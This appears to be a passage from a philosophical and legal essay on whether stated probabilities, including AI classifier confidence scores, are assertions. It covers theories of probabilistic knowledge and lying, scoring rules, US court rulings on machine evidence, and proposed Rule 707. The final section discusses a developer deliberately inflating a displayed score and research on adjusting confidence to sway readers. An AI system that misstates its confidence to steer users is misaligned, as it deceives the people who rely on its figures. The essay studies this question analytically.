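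Philosophers have usually held that only full beliefs can be knowledge, and have assessed credences as justified or unjustified. Moss argues that a credence can be knowledge too. On her view, someone with a credence of 0.4 that it is raining may know something by having that credence, without any further belief about frequencies or evidence. Moss calls what that person knows a probabilistic content. The content of a plain statement is commonly taken to be the set of possible situations in which it is true. The content of "It is 85% likely to be malignant" is instead the set of all probability functions that assign 0.85 to the lesion being malignant. According to the review of *Probabilistic Knowledge* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Moss treats even "There is life on Mars" in this way, though its content is only "nominally" probabilistic.

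Greco's *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss* traces the view that people can know probabilistic claims to two truisms. People can say what they believe, and when things go well, they know what they are talking about. If people can believe and say that a lesion is probably malignant, it would be strange if they could never know it.

MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, uses a legal example to show what the view adds. The organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying, and they want to sue Elwood, who was in the audience. A civil claim only has to be more likely than not, and the statistics justify a credence of 0.6 that Elwood climbed the fence. Still, it seems wrong to find against him. According to Moss, this is because the organisers do not know that he is 0.6 likely to have climbed it, since they cannot rule out that he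 is an exception to the statistics.

This seems to be a problem for a company that relies on its records. It knows that 70% of lesions with a given raw score are malignant, but it may be unable to rule out that this patient is an exception. By Moss's reasoning, the company might then know the frequency without knowing that her lesion is 70% likely to be malignant. The comparison is not exact, however, because the organisers have no evidence about Elwood except that he was there, whereas the score depends on a photograph of the patient's own lesion. Any view of this kind faces the question of how much individual evidence is enough.

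The distinction between justified and known credences also covers cases of luck. Suppose a server swaps two patients' results, and both happen to be 70%. A doctor who reads the wrong patient's result forms a justified credence of 0.70, the same credence the right result would have given her. But it seems to fall short of knowledge, as an ordinary belief does when it is true by accident.

The main objection is that people can only know what is true. MacFarlane illustrates it with a fair coin that someone has tossed but not looked at. She seems to know that it is 0.5 likely to have landed heads. But if it landed heads, it is not 0.5 likely to have landed heads, and the same holds if it landed tails. Since it landed one way or the other, it seems not to be 0.5 likely to have landed heads, so she cannot have known that it was. Moss answers that the argument is invalid because it needs the premise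 that either the coin certainly landed heads or it certainly landed tails. Someone who has not looked can accept only that it certainly landed one way or the other.

MacFarlane agrees with this answer but thinks it leaves a difficulty. Suppose a doctor claims to know that a lesion is 70% likely to be malignant, and orders a biopsy that will settle the matter. Next week she will believe either that it is certainly malignant or that it is certainly benign, and either way she will believe that it is not 70% likely to be malignant. If her present credence is knowledge, and so true, she must expect the biopsy to give her a false belief. That is absurd, because she ordered it to find out the truth.

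MacFarlane's own solution makes the truth of such statements relative to the information of the person assessing them. "70% likely" is then true relative to what the doctor knows today and false relative to what she will know next week. He admits that his view faces similar worries, but he thinks it can explain why her future belief will be in order. Moss rejects relative truth. She holds that the content "Bond is probably in London" is false if Bond is not there, even if the person who believes it is well justified. On this view, a doctor who says "probably malignant" of a lesion that proves benign has said something false. The two readings should be distinguished because the frequency claim behind her statement may still be true.

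MacFarlane also doubts that Moss can keep the common requirement that someone with knowledge could not easily have been wrong. A man says that his lottery ticket probably lost. An opponent replies that the ticket could easily have won, and that "it probably lost" would then have been false. On Moss's answer, the man's belief seems false in that possibility if we describe it as one in which the ticket won, but need not seem false if we describe it another way. MacFarlane objects that this concedes too much to the opponent, since the man knew all along that his ticket might win, which is why he bought it. MacFarlane suggests that Moss find another way to exclude lucky credences.

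The knowledge norm is therefore a contested standard for a doctor who expresses a credence, though credences may still be knowledge. Without that norm, we can still fault her for a careless or lucky credence by saying that it was poorly supported.

### Weaker norms

Some philosophers think the knowledge norm is too strong even for plain statements. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, separates two claims that the norm's defenders tend to confuse. Even if speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert, it does not follow that they must assert only what they know. Peter van Elswyk has suggested that a plain sentence contains an unpronounced "I know". If so, the meaning of Moore's sentences explains why they clash, without appeal to a norm. Graham also sympathises with the reply that "How do you know?" asks for reasons. Once a doctor has produced excellent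 records, nobody accepts them and then asks again how she knows.

Graham's direct evidence comes from experiments about a watch collector called Maria. A guest asks her whether she owns a certain Rolex. Her careful inventory lists one, but it is wrong. When John Turri asked participants whether Maria should tell the guest that she has the watch, more than 80% said no, which seems to favour a norm that requires truth.

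But "should" can refer to a rule or to what would serve a person's aims. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated the experiment and got a similar result, with 180 of 202 participants answering no. They then asked half of these 180 to choose between two explanations. About 64% said that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth without breaking any rule, and 35% said that she would break a rule as well. In another version, Maria had already answered the guest, and the researchers asked whether she should have said what she did. Of 200 participants, 155 found no fault with her false statement. When asked to explain, 139 of the 155 said that she had broken no rule, because she had the best reasons to believe what she said. They chose this over the explanation that defenders of the knowledge norm give, which is that such people are excusing a breach of the rule.

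On the frequency reading, a stated probability is a factual claim, so these results should carry over to it. Suppose a developer's careful tests showed that 85% of lesions with a certain score were malignant, but the true rate is 70%. His claim of 85% breaks the truth and knowledge norms, but he had good reasons for it, and most participants would presumably say that he was permitted to assert it. The developer who has seen records showing 70% has no such defence. Graham concludes that an assertion can be permissible without expressing knowledge, although the best assertions do express it.

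Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, go further and argue that a speaker may assert whatever she believes, and that belief requires little confidence. For example, if Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that his friend John will bring Indian food for dinner, then on their view he can say "He'll bring Indian" when someone asks what John will bring. If Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and everybody else has one, a colleague asked who will win can even say "It'll be Claire", with a credence of only 0.25.

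They also try to undermine the argument from Moore's sentences. A contestant on a game show admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started. The host tells her to guess, and she says "The war started in 1760." Her admission and her guess are each fine, but she cannot say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." On the knowledge norm, her guess was already improper, so the norm does not explain why the combination sounds so much worse than the guess alone. One could object that a guess is not an assertion. They reply that anyone who says this must distinguish guesses from assertions without assuming that assertions have the stronger norm.

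If they are right, someone with a credence of 0.70 may say outright that a lesion is malignant, but it does not follow that she may say "85%". On their view she should say what she believes about the question, and if the question is how likely malignancy is, she believes the answer is 70%. A weak norm reduces the evidence a speaker needs, but it does not permit her to give a figure she thinks is wrong.

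The standard may also vary with the situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Goldberg's proposal that the support a speaker needs depends on what the people in the conversation can reasonably expect of one another. A patient who asks a dermatologist for a probability can expect a figure based on an examination or on records, while friends guessing about dinner expect very little.

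### A doctor who overstates the risk

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.70 that a lesion is malignant and tells the patient, "It is 85% likely to be malignant." The probability she states differs from her own credence, but she has not simply said something she believes to be false, since she does think the lesion is probably malignant.

On the frequency reading, the traditional definition of lying is easy to apply to her. If she thinks that about 70% of such lesions are malignant, she believes that "85%" is false. If she is only reporting the network's raw score, her statement is true and sincere, although the patient may interpret it as a different claim. The definition is harder to apply on the credence reading, and philosophers have recently proposed several tests for speakers who are unsure whether a statement is true.

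Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, counts an assertion as a lie only if the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. His example is a political leader who says that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If the leader thinks it probably doesn't, he is lying, even though he is not sure. If he thinks it probably does, he is exaggerating his confidence but not lying. Marsili's condition falls between two that Thomas Carson proposed. The stricter one requires the speaker to think the statement is false or probably false. The looser one requires only that the speaker not believe it, so it counts as liars people who have no idea whether their statements are true. Marsili thinks such people are misleading but not lying. A developer who displayed "85%" without checking the records might be a liar under the looser condition but not under Marsili's.

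Under Marsili's condition, whether the doctor has lied depends on what she asserts. If she asserts that the lesion is malignant, and the number only shows how confident she is, she has not lied, because she thinks it more likely malignant than not. If she asserts that the probability is 85%, she has lied, because she is far more confident that this is false than that it is true. Marsili allows for both uses of words like "probably" and "certainly", but he thinks they usually express the speaker's degree of belief and are not part of what she asserts. In that case, a speaker is insincere if the degree of belief she expresses differs significantly from the one she has. The doctor's differ by 0.15, but Marsili does not say how large a difference must be to count as significant.

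Marsili thinks the direction of the gap between stated and actual confidence also matters. A speaker with a credence of 0.75 misstates her confidence by 0.25 whether she says "certainly" or "perhaps", but "certainly" usually seems more insincere. He thinks this is because "certainly" commits her more strongly to the truth of the claim. That explanation works less well for numbers. Suppose a doctor is less than 85% confident that a lesion is malignant. "85% likely to be malignant" overstates her confidence that it is malignant, while "15% likely to be benign" understates her confidence that it is benign. The two sentences give the patient the same information, so it is hard to see how one could be the worse lie. A number seems to be part of what the doctor asserts, more so than "certainly" is.

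### Whether the hearer ends up worse off

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, proposes that a speaker lies only if she expects that the hearer, if he trusts her, will end up with a less accurate credence in what she asserts. He calls this expected loss of accuracy "expected epistemic damage". It matters because people need accurate credences to get what they want. A rational speaker regards her own credence as the best available, so she must expect a hearer who moves away from it to become less accurate.

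Krauss thinks that requiring a liar to believe her statement false draws an arbitrary line, like defining theft to cover only property worth at least $100. He argues that Marsili's condition also misses cases that are wrong in the same way as lies. Suppose a speaker with credence 0.51 in a statement asserts it outright to someone with credence 0.5, expecting his credence to rise to 0.8, much further from her own. Under Marsili's condition she isn't lying, because she thinks the statement slightly more likely true than false.

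Krauss writes about plain assertions, but we can adapt his test to the doctor by measuring how far the patient's credence is from her 0.70. If the patient moves from 0.40 to 0.85, the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.15, so she expects him to end up more accurate and passes the test. If he moves from 0.60 to 0.85, the distance rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and she fails. She passes unless he starts between 0.55 and 0.85. If two relatives are in the room, one at 0.40 and one at 0.60, the same sentence passes the test for the first and fails it for the second.

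The result also depends on how much the patient trusts her. If he starts at 0.60 and her "85%" moves him only to 0.75, the distance falls to 0.05. In *Lying, more or less* (2020), Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer used computer simulations to study how the damage from partial lies depends on the hearer's trust and on how severe the lies are. Krauss's test depends on what the speaker expects, so a doctor who is unsure how patients will respond may be unsure whether she is about to fail it.

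Krauss considers a case like the patient who starts at 0.40. A speaker has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and knows that her hearer's is 0.9. She tells him the statement is false to bring his credence down to about 0.6. Krauss accepts that his test does not count this as a lie, and says most people would agree because the speaker is trying to make her hearer more accurate. If some would still call it a lie, he thinks that is acceptable because the test covers many other cases.

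*Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* (Benton 2018) gives a counterexample that is harder to accept. A speaker is certain of something and knows that her hearer is certain of the opposite, but she tells him that he is right. This is surely a lie, but it cannot make him less accurate, because he is already as wrong as he can be. If his credence in the falsehood had been 0.9 instead of 1, she could have expected to raise it a little, and her statement could then have counted as a lie under Krauss's test. Benton argues that such a small difference in the hearer cannot decide whether the speaker is lying.

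The same problem arises for stated probabilities. Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.70 but tells the patient "85%", and his credence is already 0.85. His credence doesn't change, so she does no damage, even though she has given him a figure she doesn't believe and confirmed his belief in it.

Another of Benton's objections applies less directly to the doctor. If speaker and hearer both have a credence of 0.8 in something, and the speaker asserts it outright, the hearer's credence may rise above 0.8. On Krauss's account, this does the same damage as a lie, although the speaker is trying to tell the truth. A doctor who says "80%" avoids this, because a patient who already has a credence of 0.8 has no reason to change it. Numbers let honest speakers avoid accidentally overstating their confidence, which makes deliberate overstatement harder to excuse.

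In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili replies to Krauss that defining lying is a separate task from explaining how much harm a lie threatens to do. He thinks a lie is wrong, other things being equal, because it breaks a norm of sincerity, and the breach is worse the more confident the speaker is that her statement is false. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and he suggests that Krauss's expected damage measures how bad the attempt is. This distinction fits the doctor's case. She is equally insincere whether the patient starts at 0.40 or 0.60, but she expects to leave him with a worse estimate only in the second case. In the first case, she can offer the improvement in his estimate as a justification for her insincerity.

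### Lying by degrees

If insincerity comes in degrees, lying might too. In *Gradual Lies*, a 2026 conference abstract, Jung defines the degree of a lie as the degree of the assertion minus the degree of the belief. Phrases such as "I swear" and "definitely" strengthen an assertion, and "I think" weakens it. Marsili holds that sincerity comes in degrees, but denies that one statement can be more of a lie than another.

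To get a single degree of lying from Jung's definition in the doctor's case, we would have to put commitment and credence on a common scale and decide which claim they concern. The obvious approach is to subtract 0.70 from 0.85, which makes her statement a lie of degree 0.15 and has the advantage of not depending on what the patient already thinks. But this treats the number as the strength of the assertion, and the two are different. A doctor can raise or lower the strength without changing the figure, by saying "I swear it's 85%" or "I think it's 85%, but don't hold me to it". If what counts is how strongly she asserts that the probability is 85%, and how far she believes this, then "I swear it's 85%" is close to a complete lie, since she hardly believes it at all.

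The subtraction also gives −0.15 for a doctor who says "55%" when her credence is 0.70. She has misled her patient by the same amount in the other direction, which may put the patient in more danger. Taking the absolute value would fix this, but it would also count every cautious understatement as a small lie.

Jung criticises Krauss for excluding bald-faced lies, which speakers do not expect anyone to believe. Krauss seems to have an answer, since he asks what would happen if the hearer did trust the speaker. Benton's counterexample is more damaging, because the hearer in it may trust the speaker completely and still be unable to become less accurate.

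### What a scoring rule adds

A scoring rule compares the doctor's number with whether the lesion is malignant, while the tests for lying compare it with her credence. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the lesion is malignant and 0 if it is benign. Lower scores are better. If the lesion is malignant, a report of 0.70 scores 0.09 and a report of 0.85 scores 0.0225. If it is benign, the same reports score 0.49 and 0.7225.

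A doctor with a credence of 0.70 can work out which report she should expect to do better:

- For reporting 0.70, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- For reporting 0.85, it is 0.7 × 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.7225 = 0.2325.

The expected score for any report *r* is 0.21 + (*r* − 0.70)², which is lowest when *r* is 0.70. A scoring rule is proper if a person always gets the best expected score by reporting her actual credence. The logarithmic penalty that developers commonly use to train classifiers is also proper.

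Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the unsquared difference between the report and the outcome, the doctor would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.70, 0.36 for reporting 0.85 and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. This rule encourages her to exaggerate, even though it always gives a lower penalty to a credence closer to the truth.

Krauss says he can set aside most disputes about how to measure accuracy, but his test needs a proper rule because it assumes that a speaker expects her own credence to be the most accurate. Under the unsquared rule, she doesn't. Even proper rules can give different results for the same hearer. If the patient moves from 0.53 to 0.85, the doctor's expected Brier score for his credence falls from about 0.239 to 0.2325, which is an improvement, but his expected penalty under the logarithmic rule rises from about 0.67 to 0.68. The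 doctor would pass the test on the first measure and fail it on the second, which is awkward if the test is meant to determine whether she lied.

A scoring rule gives the credence reading a standard that the truth norm could not, because it grades a stated probability without calling it true or false. But a single score reveals little about sincerity. The doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that the lesion is malignant, and if it is, her exaggerated report of 0.85 will score better than an honest one. The penalty for exaggerating shows up only over many patients. Over 100 such patients, she should expect a total Brier penalty of 21 if she reports 0.70 each time and 23.25 if she reports 0.85.

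A proper scoring rule also gives a forecaster an incentive to report her credence, but an incentive alone is not a norm of assertion. Graham makes a similar point about social norms in general. Going to the gym may be good for someone's health, but that does not mean a social norm requires it. Suppose a hospital runs a forecasting competition for its doctors, and no patient sees the entries. A doctor who enters 85% when her own estimate is different has played badly, but she has not deceived a patient or given anyone grounds to complain that she lied.

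Other incentives can also outweigh the incentive to be honest. If the hospital fines its doctors £100 multiplied by their Brier score, the exaggeration costs the doctor an expected £2.25 per patient. If she earns £50 for every extra biopsy and the higher figure persuades enough people to have one, she makes more money by exaggerating. A sincerity norm would still apply to her, and the payment would make us more inclined to accuse her of breaking it.

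A scoring rule also does not require speakers to have good grounds when they state a probability. A doctor who glances at a lesion and hastily forms a credence of 0.70 still expects her best score from reporting 0.70. The rule gives her some reason to look more carefully next time, but she does not break it by reporting 0.70 today. Her report does violate the knowledge norm, as well as a norm that requires only good reasons.

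Similarly, training a network under a proper scoring rule does not create a duty to the patient who reads its scores. That duty arises only if somebody presents the number to her in a way that entitles her to expect an honest estimate and to object if she doesn't get one.

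## How courts separate machine readings from human statements

US courts have had to decide whether a machine's output is an assertion, because the hearsay rule covers only assertions. The rule generally stops a party from proving a fact by reporting what somebody said about it outside the courtroom. If a witness repeats a neighbour's claim to have seen the defendant running away, the defence cannot cross-examine the neighbour, who may have lied or misremembered. In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause also gives defendants the right to face and question the witnesses against them. A defendant therefore has a reason to argue that a damaging printout is a statement rather than a reading, and the prosecutor has a reason to disagree.

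### A marker on a map

Kozinski (2015), in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, applied the hearsay rule to a map for a federal appeals court. Border Patrol agents had arrested Lizarraga-Tirado on a dark night near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said that he had still been in Mexico and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a GPS device. The prosecution showed a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack north of the border, labelled with coordinates that matched hers. The defence could question the agent about how she had recorded the coordinates, but not about the image or the tack, because she had made neither. The defence objected that the image and the tack were both hearsay.

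Kozinski first considered the satellite image. His court had already held that a photograph is not hearsay, because it depicts a scene and contains no assertion. He saw no relevant difference between a photograph and a satellite image.

Kozinski found the tack harder to classify because he thought that labelled markers do make assertions. The label "Starbucks" beside a building asserts that people can buy a Frappuccino there. Google Earth lets users add a tack in two ways. A user can click on a spot and type any label, which Kozinski compared to drawing an X on a paper map and writing "hidden treasure" beside it. He called this kind of tack "classic hearsay". Alternatively, the user can type in coordinates and let the program place the tack. Kozinski concluded that the program then makes the assertion without human intervention. The hearsay rule does not apply to that assertion, because the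 Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something that a person asserts.

Nobody had testified about whether a person or Google Earth had placed the tack the jury saw. The judges typed the coordinates into the program themselves, got an identical tack, and concluded that the program had placed the original.

Kozinski accepted that a machine can malfunction and that people can tamper with it, but he left these problems to the rules of authentication. Under those rules, the party offering the evidence must show that the machine is reliable and correctly calibrated and that its input data were accurate. Lizarraga-Tirado had not raised an authentication objection, and the court upheld his conviction.

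The decision gives weaker support than it seems to for the view that AI systems make assertions. Kozinski said that the program made an assertion, but he treated the tack exactly like an instrument reading, and the result would have been the same if he had said that an automatic tack asserts nothing. He also did not ask whether Google asserts the tack's position through its program. He considered only the user who types the coordinates, who "has no role in figuring out where the tack will be placed".

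Roth reports in *Machine Testimony* that other courts and some scholars treat a human as the true source of whatever a machine conveys. Roth cites a 2008 Delaware decision that excluded MapQuest's estimates of driving times or distances as hearsay.

On Kozinski's reasoning, "malignant, 85%" is not hearsay if a classifier computed it, even though a person uploaded the photograph. The same text is hearsay if a dermatologist typed it into the results box and a party offers it to prove that the lesion was probably malignant. A reader may be unable to tell which happened, just as the jury could not tell whether a person or the program had placed the tack.

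### A likelihood ratio in a murder trial

The disputed output in a New York murder case was itself a number. *People v Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022) describes the evidence that John Wakefield had strangled a man with a guitar amplifier cord. The state police laboratory found mixtures of several people's DNA on the cord and on the victim's shirt collar and forearm. Its method ignored signals below a fixed threshold, which left too little data to calculate a statistic for the cord. For the back of the collar, it put the probability that an unrelated person had contributed at 1 in 1,088. The company Cybergenetics then analysed the laboratory's electronic data with its program TrueAllele, which also uses the weak signals. The program produced likelihood ratios of 5.88 billion for the cord, 56.1 million for the forearm and 170 quintillion for the back of the collar.

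A likelihood ratio is the probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed, divided by their probability if an unrelated person did instead. Unlike a confidence score, it does not indicate how likely the conclusion is. According to DiFiore's opinion, the forearm result meant that Wakefield was 56.1 million times more likely than an unrelated person to be a contributor. That is correct only if the two possibilities were equally likely before the test. If the other evidence had put the odds at a million to one against his being a contributor, the test would have changed them to about 56 to 1 in favour. A person can therefore misstate a ratio that the program calculated correctly.

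Wakefield's lawyers argued that TrueAllele's source code was the real witness. Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, testified at the trial, but they called him a surrogate and asked to see the code. When the trial judge asked how anyone could cross-examine a computer program, the lawyers replied that their experts would read the code and the lawyers would then question Perlin. The judge denied their request for the code.

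In 2019, the first appeal court held that the TrueAllele report was "testimonial", which meant that the Confrontation Clause applied, but that the source code was not a declarant, the legal term for whoever makes a statement. It relied on Perlin's account, in which the analyst chooses the data and the conditions for analysing them, decides what questions to ask the computer and how many cycles it should run, and makes the comparisons that yield the likelihood ratios. The court called Perlin the defendant's "true accuser", and the defence had been able to question him.

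New York's highest court agreed with both conclusions in 2022. DiFiore wrote that the report was testimonial because Cybergenetics had prepared it at the prosecutors' request for a pending case. She mentioned the analyst's role, but also reasoned separately that even if TrueAllele has some artificial intelligence, "the source code is not an entity that can be cross-examined". Cross-examination is meant to test a witness's memory and conscience in front of a jury that can watch the witness answer.

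The 2019 reason becomes weaker as analysts make fewer choices, and it would hardly apply to display A, where nobody at the developer sees the lesion or the score. The 2022 reason would apply even if the analyst only pressed a button. But the inability to cross-examine something is a strange reason for denying that it is a declarant, because courts normally exclude an absent person's statement for the same reason. The absent person might have come to court, while source code never could, but this difference shows only that cross-examination is a poor way to find errors in a program, not that the program asserts nothing. The reason is also less convincing for a chatbot, which can answer questions about its "85%", although it cannot take an oath and has no demeanour for the jury to observe.

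DiFiore found support in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico*, a United States Supreme Court case about a laboratory report on a driver's blood alcohol. The Court rejected the argument that the testing machine was the "true accuser" and the analyst a "mere scrivener". The analyst had certified that the sample arrived intact, that its number matched the case and that he had followed the protocol, and the defence was entitled to question him about those claims. DiFiore concluded that the Court had implicitly rejected the idea of a machine declarant. The ruling is weak support for that conclusion, since the analyst could have been a witness whether or not the machine was one too.

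On either court's reasoning, the statements in the report come from people. This is close to the view that a developer asserts a score through its software, though the facts were unusually favourable to it. Cybergenetics produced a report about this defendant for this trial, and its founder, Perlin, defended the result in person. But Judge Rivera, who agreed only that the conviction should stand, thought TrueAllele eliminates "all but the most rudimentary" human participation. Perlin had testified, "The computer does the work, we don't, we just set up the variables."

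### Errors that hearsay law does not catch

Roth argued in 2017 that courts ask the wrong question when they look for a person behind a machine's output. The hearsay rule exists because human statements can mislead through insincerity, ambiguity, failing memory and misperception. Machines can also mislead a jury, through what she calls "black box dangers".

A machine has no dishonest character, but its programming can make it produce falsehoods by design, whether a person wrote the faulty instruction or the machine learned it from data. Its output can also be imprecise or ambiguous, and a mistake in the program or the input can make it analyse an event wrongly. These errors are harder to notice when nobody can inspect how the machine works. In Lizarraga-Tirado, for example, the jury saw a tack on a map but heard no testimony about how it got there.

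Roth also doubts that questioning a person is always the remedy. She compares a machine to a human expert, whose opinions owe much to teachers and colleagues but who is still a source of them. Similarly, programmers influence a machine's output but are not its only source. An expert witness may simply repeat what a machine produced, and cross-examining that witness can then suggest that somebody has checked the machine when nobody has.

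She would rather give juries the means to judge a machine than exclude machine evidence wholesale, partly because people turned to machines to avoid human failings. Developers could test their software before anyone uses it in a case, for instance, and the other side could run it with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. If a program's claims cannot be properly examined without the source code, its owner should have to disclose the code. She thinks a machine can even be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, because the right of confrontation should guarantee a meaningful chance to discredit the evidence. By that reasoning, the request by Wakefield's lawyers would be reasonable, even though source code cannot be cross-examined.

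None of this requires machines to make assertions. Roth uses the word "conveyances" instead, because an assertion in hearsay law requires an intention to assert. Her category of evidence that depends on a source's credibility ranges from pendulum clocks to DNA software. A clock's "credibility" seems to be only its reliability, so someone who thinks that a confidence score is an instrument reading could accept her whole argument. She also notes that a machine's statements of probability can be well or badly calibrated. A jury that saw display A would need to know about the 70% in the developer's records, but the hearsay rule would not help it find out.

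### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has tried to deal with such errors by treating some machine output like expert opinion. Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. But a party might offer an AI system's conclusion through a witness who merely "pressed the button" (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Rule 702 does not clearly cover such a witness. Furman's committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, expects the hearsay rule not to apply either, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

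The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the rule's main provision would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and Rule 702 would govern that evidence if it came from a witness. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the committee's example, an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. Display A could be the same kind of evidence.

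The published rule exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. It therefore distinguished between kinds of machines, whereas Kozinski distinguished machines from people. The classifier and the thermometer both produce their numbers without human intervention, but the classifier's output resembles an expert's opinion, and a jury has more trouble seeing how it could be wrong. A breath-alcohol tester is harder to place. It gives a single number, as a thermometer does, but Roth lists the software in such devices among the complex proprietary algorithms that courts now rely on.

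The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, for instance, feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but argued that its text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Others objected to the cost of hiring technical experts. According to testimony the committee heard in January 2026, anyone was unlikely to offer AI output without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

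In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, defining it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The new draft has no exception for simple instruments, presumably because instruments such as thermometers fall outside that definition. A party would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In its draft note, the committee told courts to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances. A clinic that relied on the calibration of its skin classifier would have to address both questions.

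The committee decided to consult specialists before publishing the new draft. The panellists it consulted in October 2026 had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were moving towards shelving the project by early November.

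The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has instead proposed extending the definition of hearsay to include statements by artificial intelligence. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his abstract, in which he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Under his proposal, courts could still admit some AI statements, because hearsay law already has ways to separate acceptable statements from unacceptable ones. Roth had rejected a similar idea because the hearsay rule relies on oaths and cross-examination, which don't suit machines. Bellin's proposal would also need a definition of artificial intelligence, and the committee got stuck trying to write one.

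### The test of human intervention

Under the hearsay rule's present definition, a chatbot's "I am 85% sure it is malignant" is not a statement, because a chatbot is not a person. Bellin's proposal, if enacted, would make the same output a statement, even though the chatbot's behavior would not have changed. Neither definition can settle whether the chatbot asserts anything in the philosophical sense, because lawmakers choose such definitions to control what juries hear. They may have good reasons to include a mere reading or to leave out a genuine assertion.

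Kozinski's test of human intervention is more useful, because it can be applied without deciding whether machines have beliefs. Somebody always writes the program and somebody usually supplies the input, so "without any human intervention" has to mean that nobody decided what this particular output would be. Displays A, B and D all pass this test. B passes because the developer chose a correction for all lesions with that raw score and did not choose 70% for this patient, and D passes despite its "I". If a dermatologist overrides the program and enters her own figure, that figure is a human statement. So is a company's general claim in its manual, which fits the suggestion that the scores themselves are only readings. Whether anyone chose the number also determines whether the norms for assertions or those for instruments apply to it.

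The judges who typed in the coordinates also found a practical way to apply the test. One can run the same photograph through the same version of a classifier and compare the scores. If they match, probably nobody chose the number for this patient. A different score is weaker evidence that someone did, because a chatbot may vary its answers without human help, and TrueAllele's method involves random sampling, which is why its analysts compare several runs.

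*Wakefield* shows that human intervention can be partial. An analyst who sets TrueAllele to assume two contributors has made a decision about this case, and a different assumption might have produced a different ratio. It seems best to treat the assumption and the calculation separately. The analyst can be asked to defend the assumption, as the analyst in *Bullcoming* could be asked about the blood sample, while the calculation needs testing like any other machine output. A score like display C is harder to divide this way, since someone has decided how far the program should depart from the evidence but has not chosen the number for any particular patient.

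## What changes when someone adjusts the score on purpose

In display C, the developer has a corrected score of 70% but shows 85% because readers rely on the system too little. He may sincerely want to improve their judgment. Experiments on whether wrong scores can help people have had conflicting results. Even clear evidence that they help would not settle whether anyone had lied.

### Fitting the score to its readers

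Vodrahalli and colleagues asked online participants four kinds of question, each with two possible answers: which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and what income level a person in census data had. Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale, and its position showed both their answer and their confidence. They then saw the AI's advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was actually an average of earlier participants' answers, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

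The researchers used data from 246 participants to model how people take advice. People changed their answers only about half the time, so the researchers used one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice at all, and another to predict how much the person's answer would change. Together, the networks simulated a reader, which let the researchers test different ways of displaying confidence.

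Their adjustment works on the log-odds of a probability *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The researchers multiplied the size of the log-odds by one constant, added another and converted the result back into a percentage. This never changes which answer the AI recommends. They chose the constants that brought the simulated readers' final answers closest to the truth. The added constant was large, so even very uncertain advice appeared fairly confident. If the added constant is 1, for example, no advice appears with less than 73% confidence.

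The researchers then recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original advice or the adjusted version. The adjusted advice made final answers more accurate in nearly all the tasks. British participants did only the painting and city tasks, and it raised their accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, or 5.2 overall. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined both countries, but the figures for single tasks are uncertain because the 50 people per task were split between the two versions.

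A further test with 100 people makes it less clear what caused the improvement. Some participants saw advice about paintings that always had the same high confidence, so only the recommended answer carried information. After the researchers allowed for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original advice, 28.5 with the adjusted advice and 29.1 with constant high confidence. The groups were small, but people seem to have benefited from confident-looking advice whether or not the confidence varied.

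Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their adjusted advice can mislead users, and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. They suggest thinking of the adjustment as a nudge for people who find probabilities hard to interpret. They did not test doctors or other experts.

### What readers make of a wrong percentage

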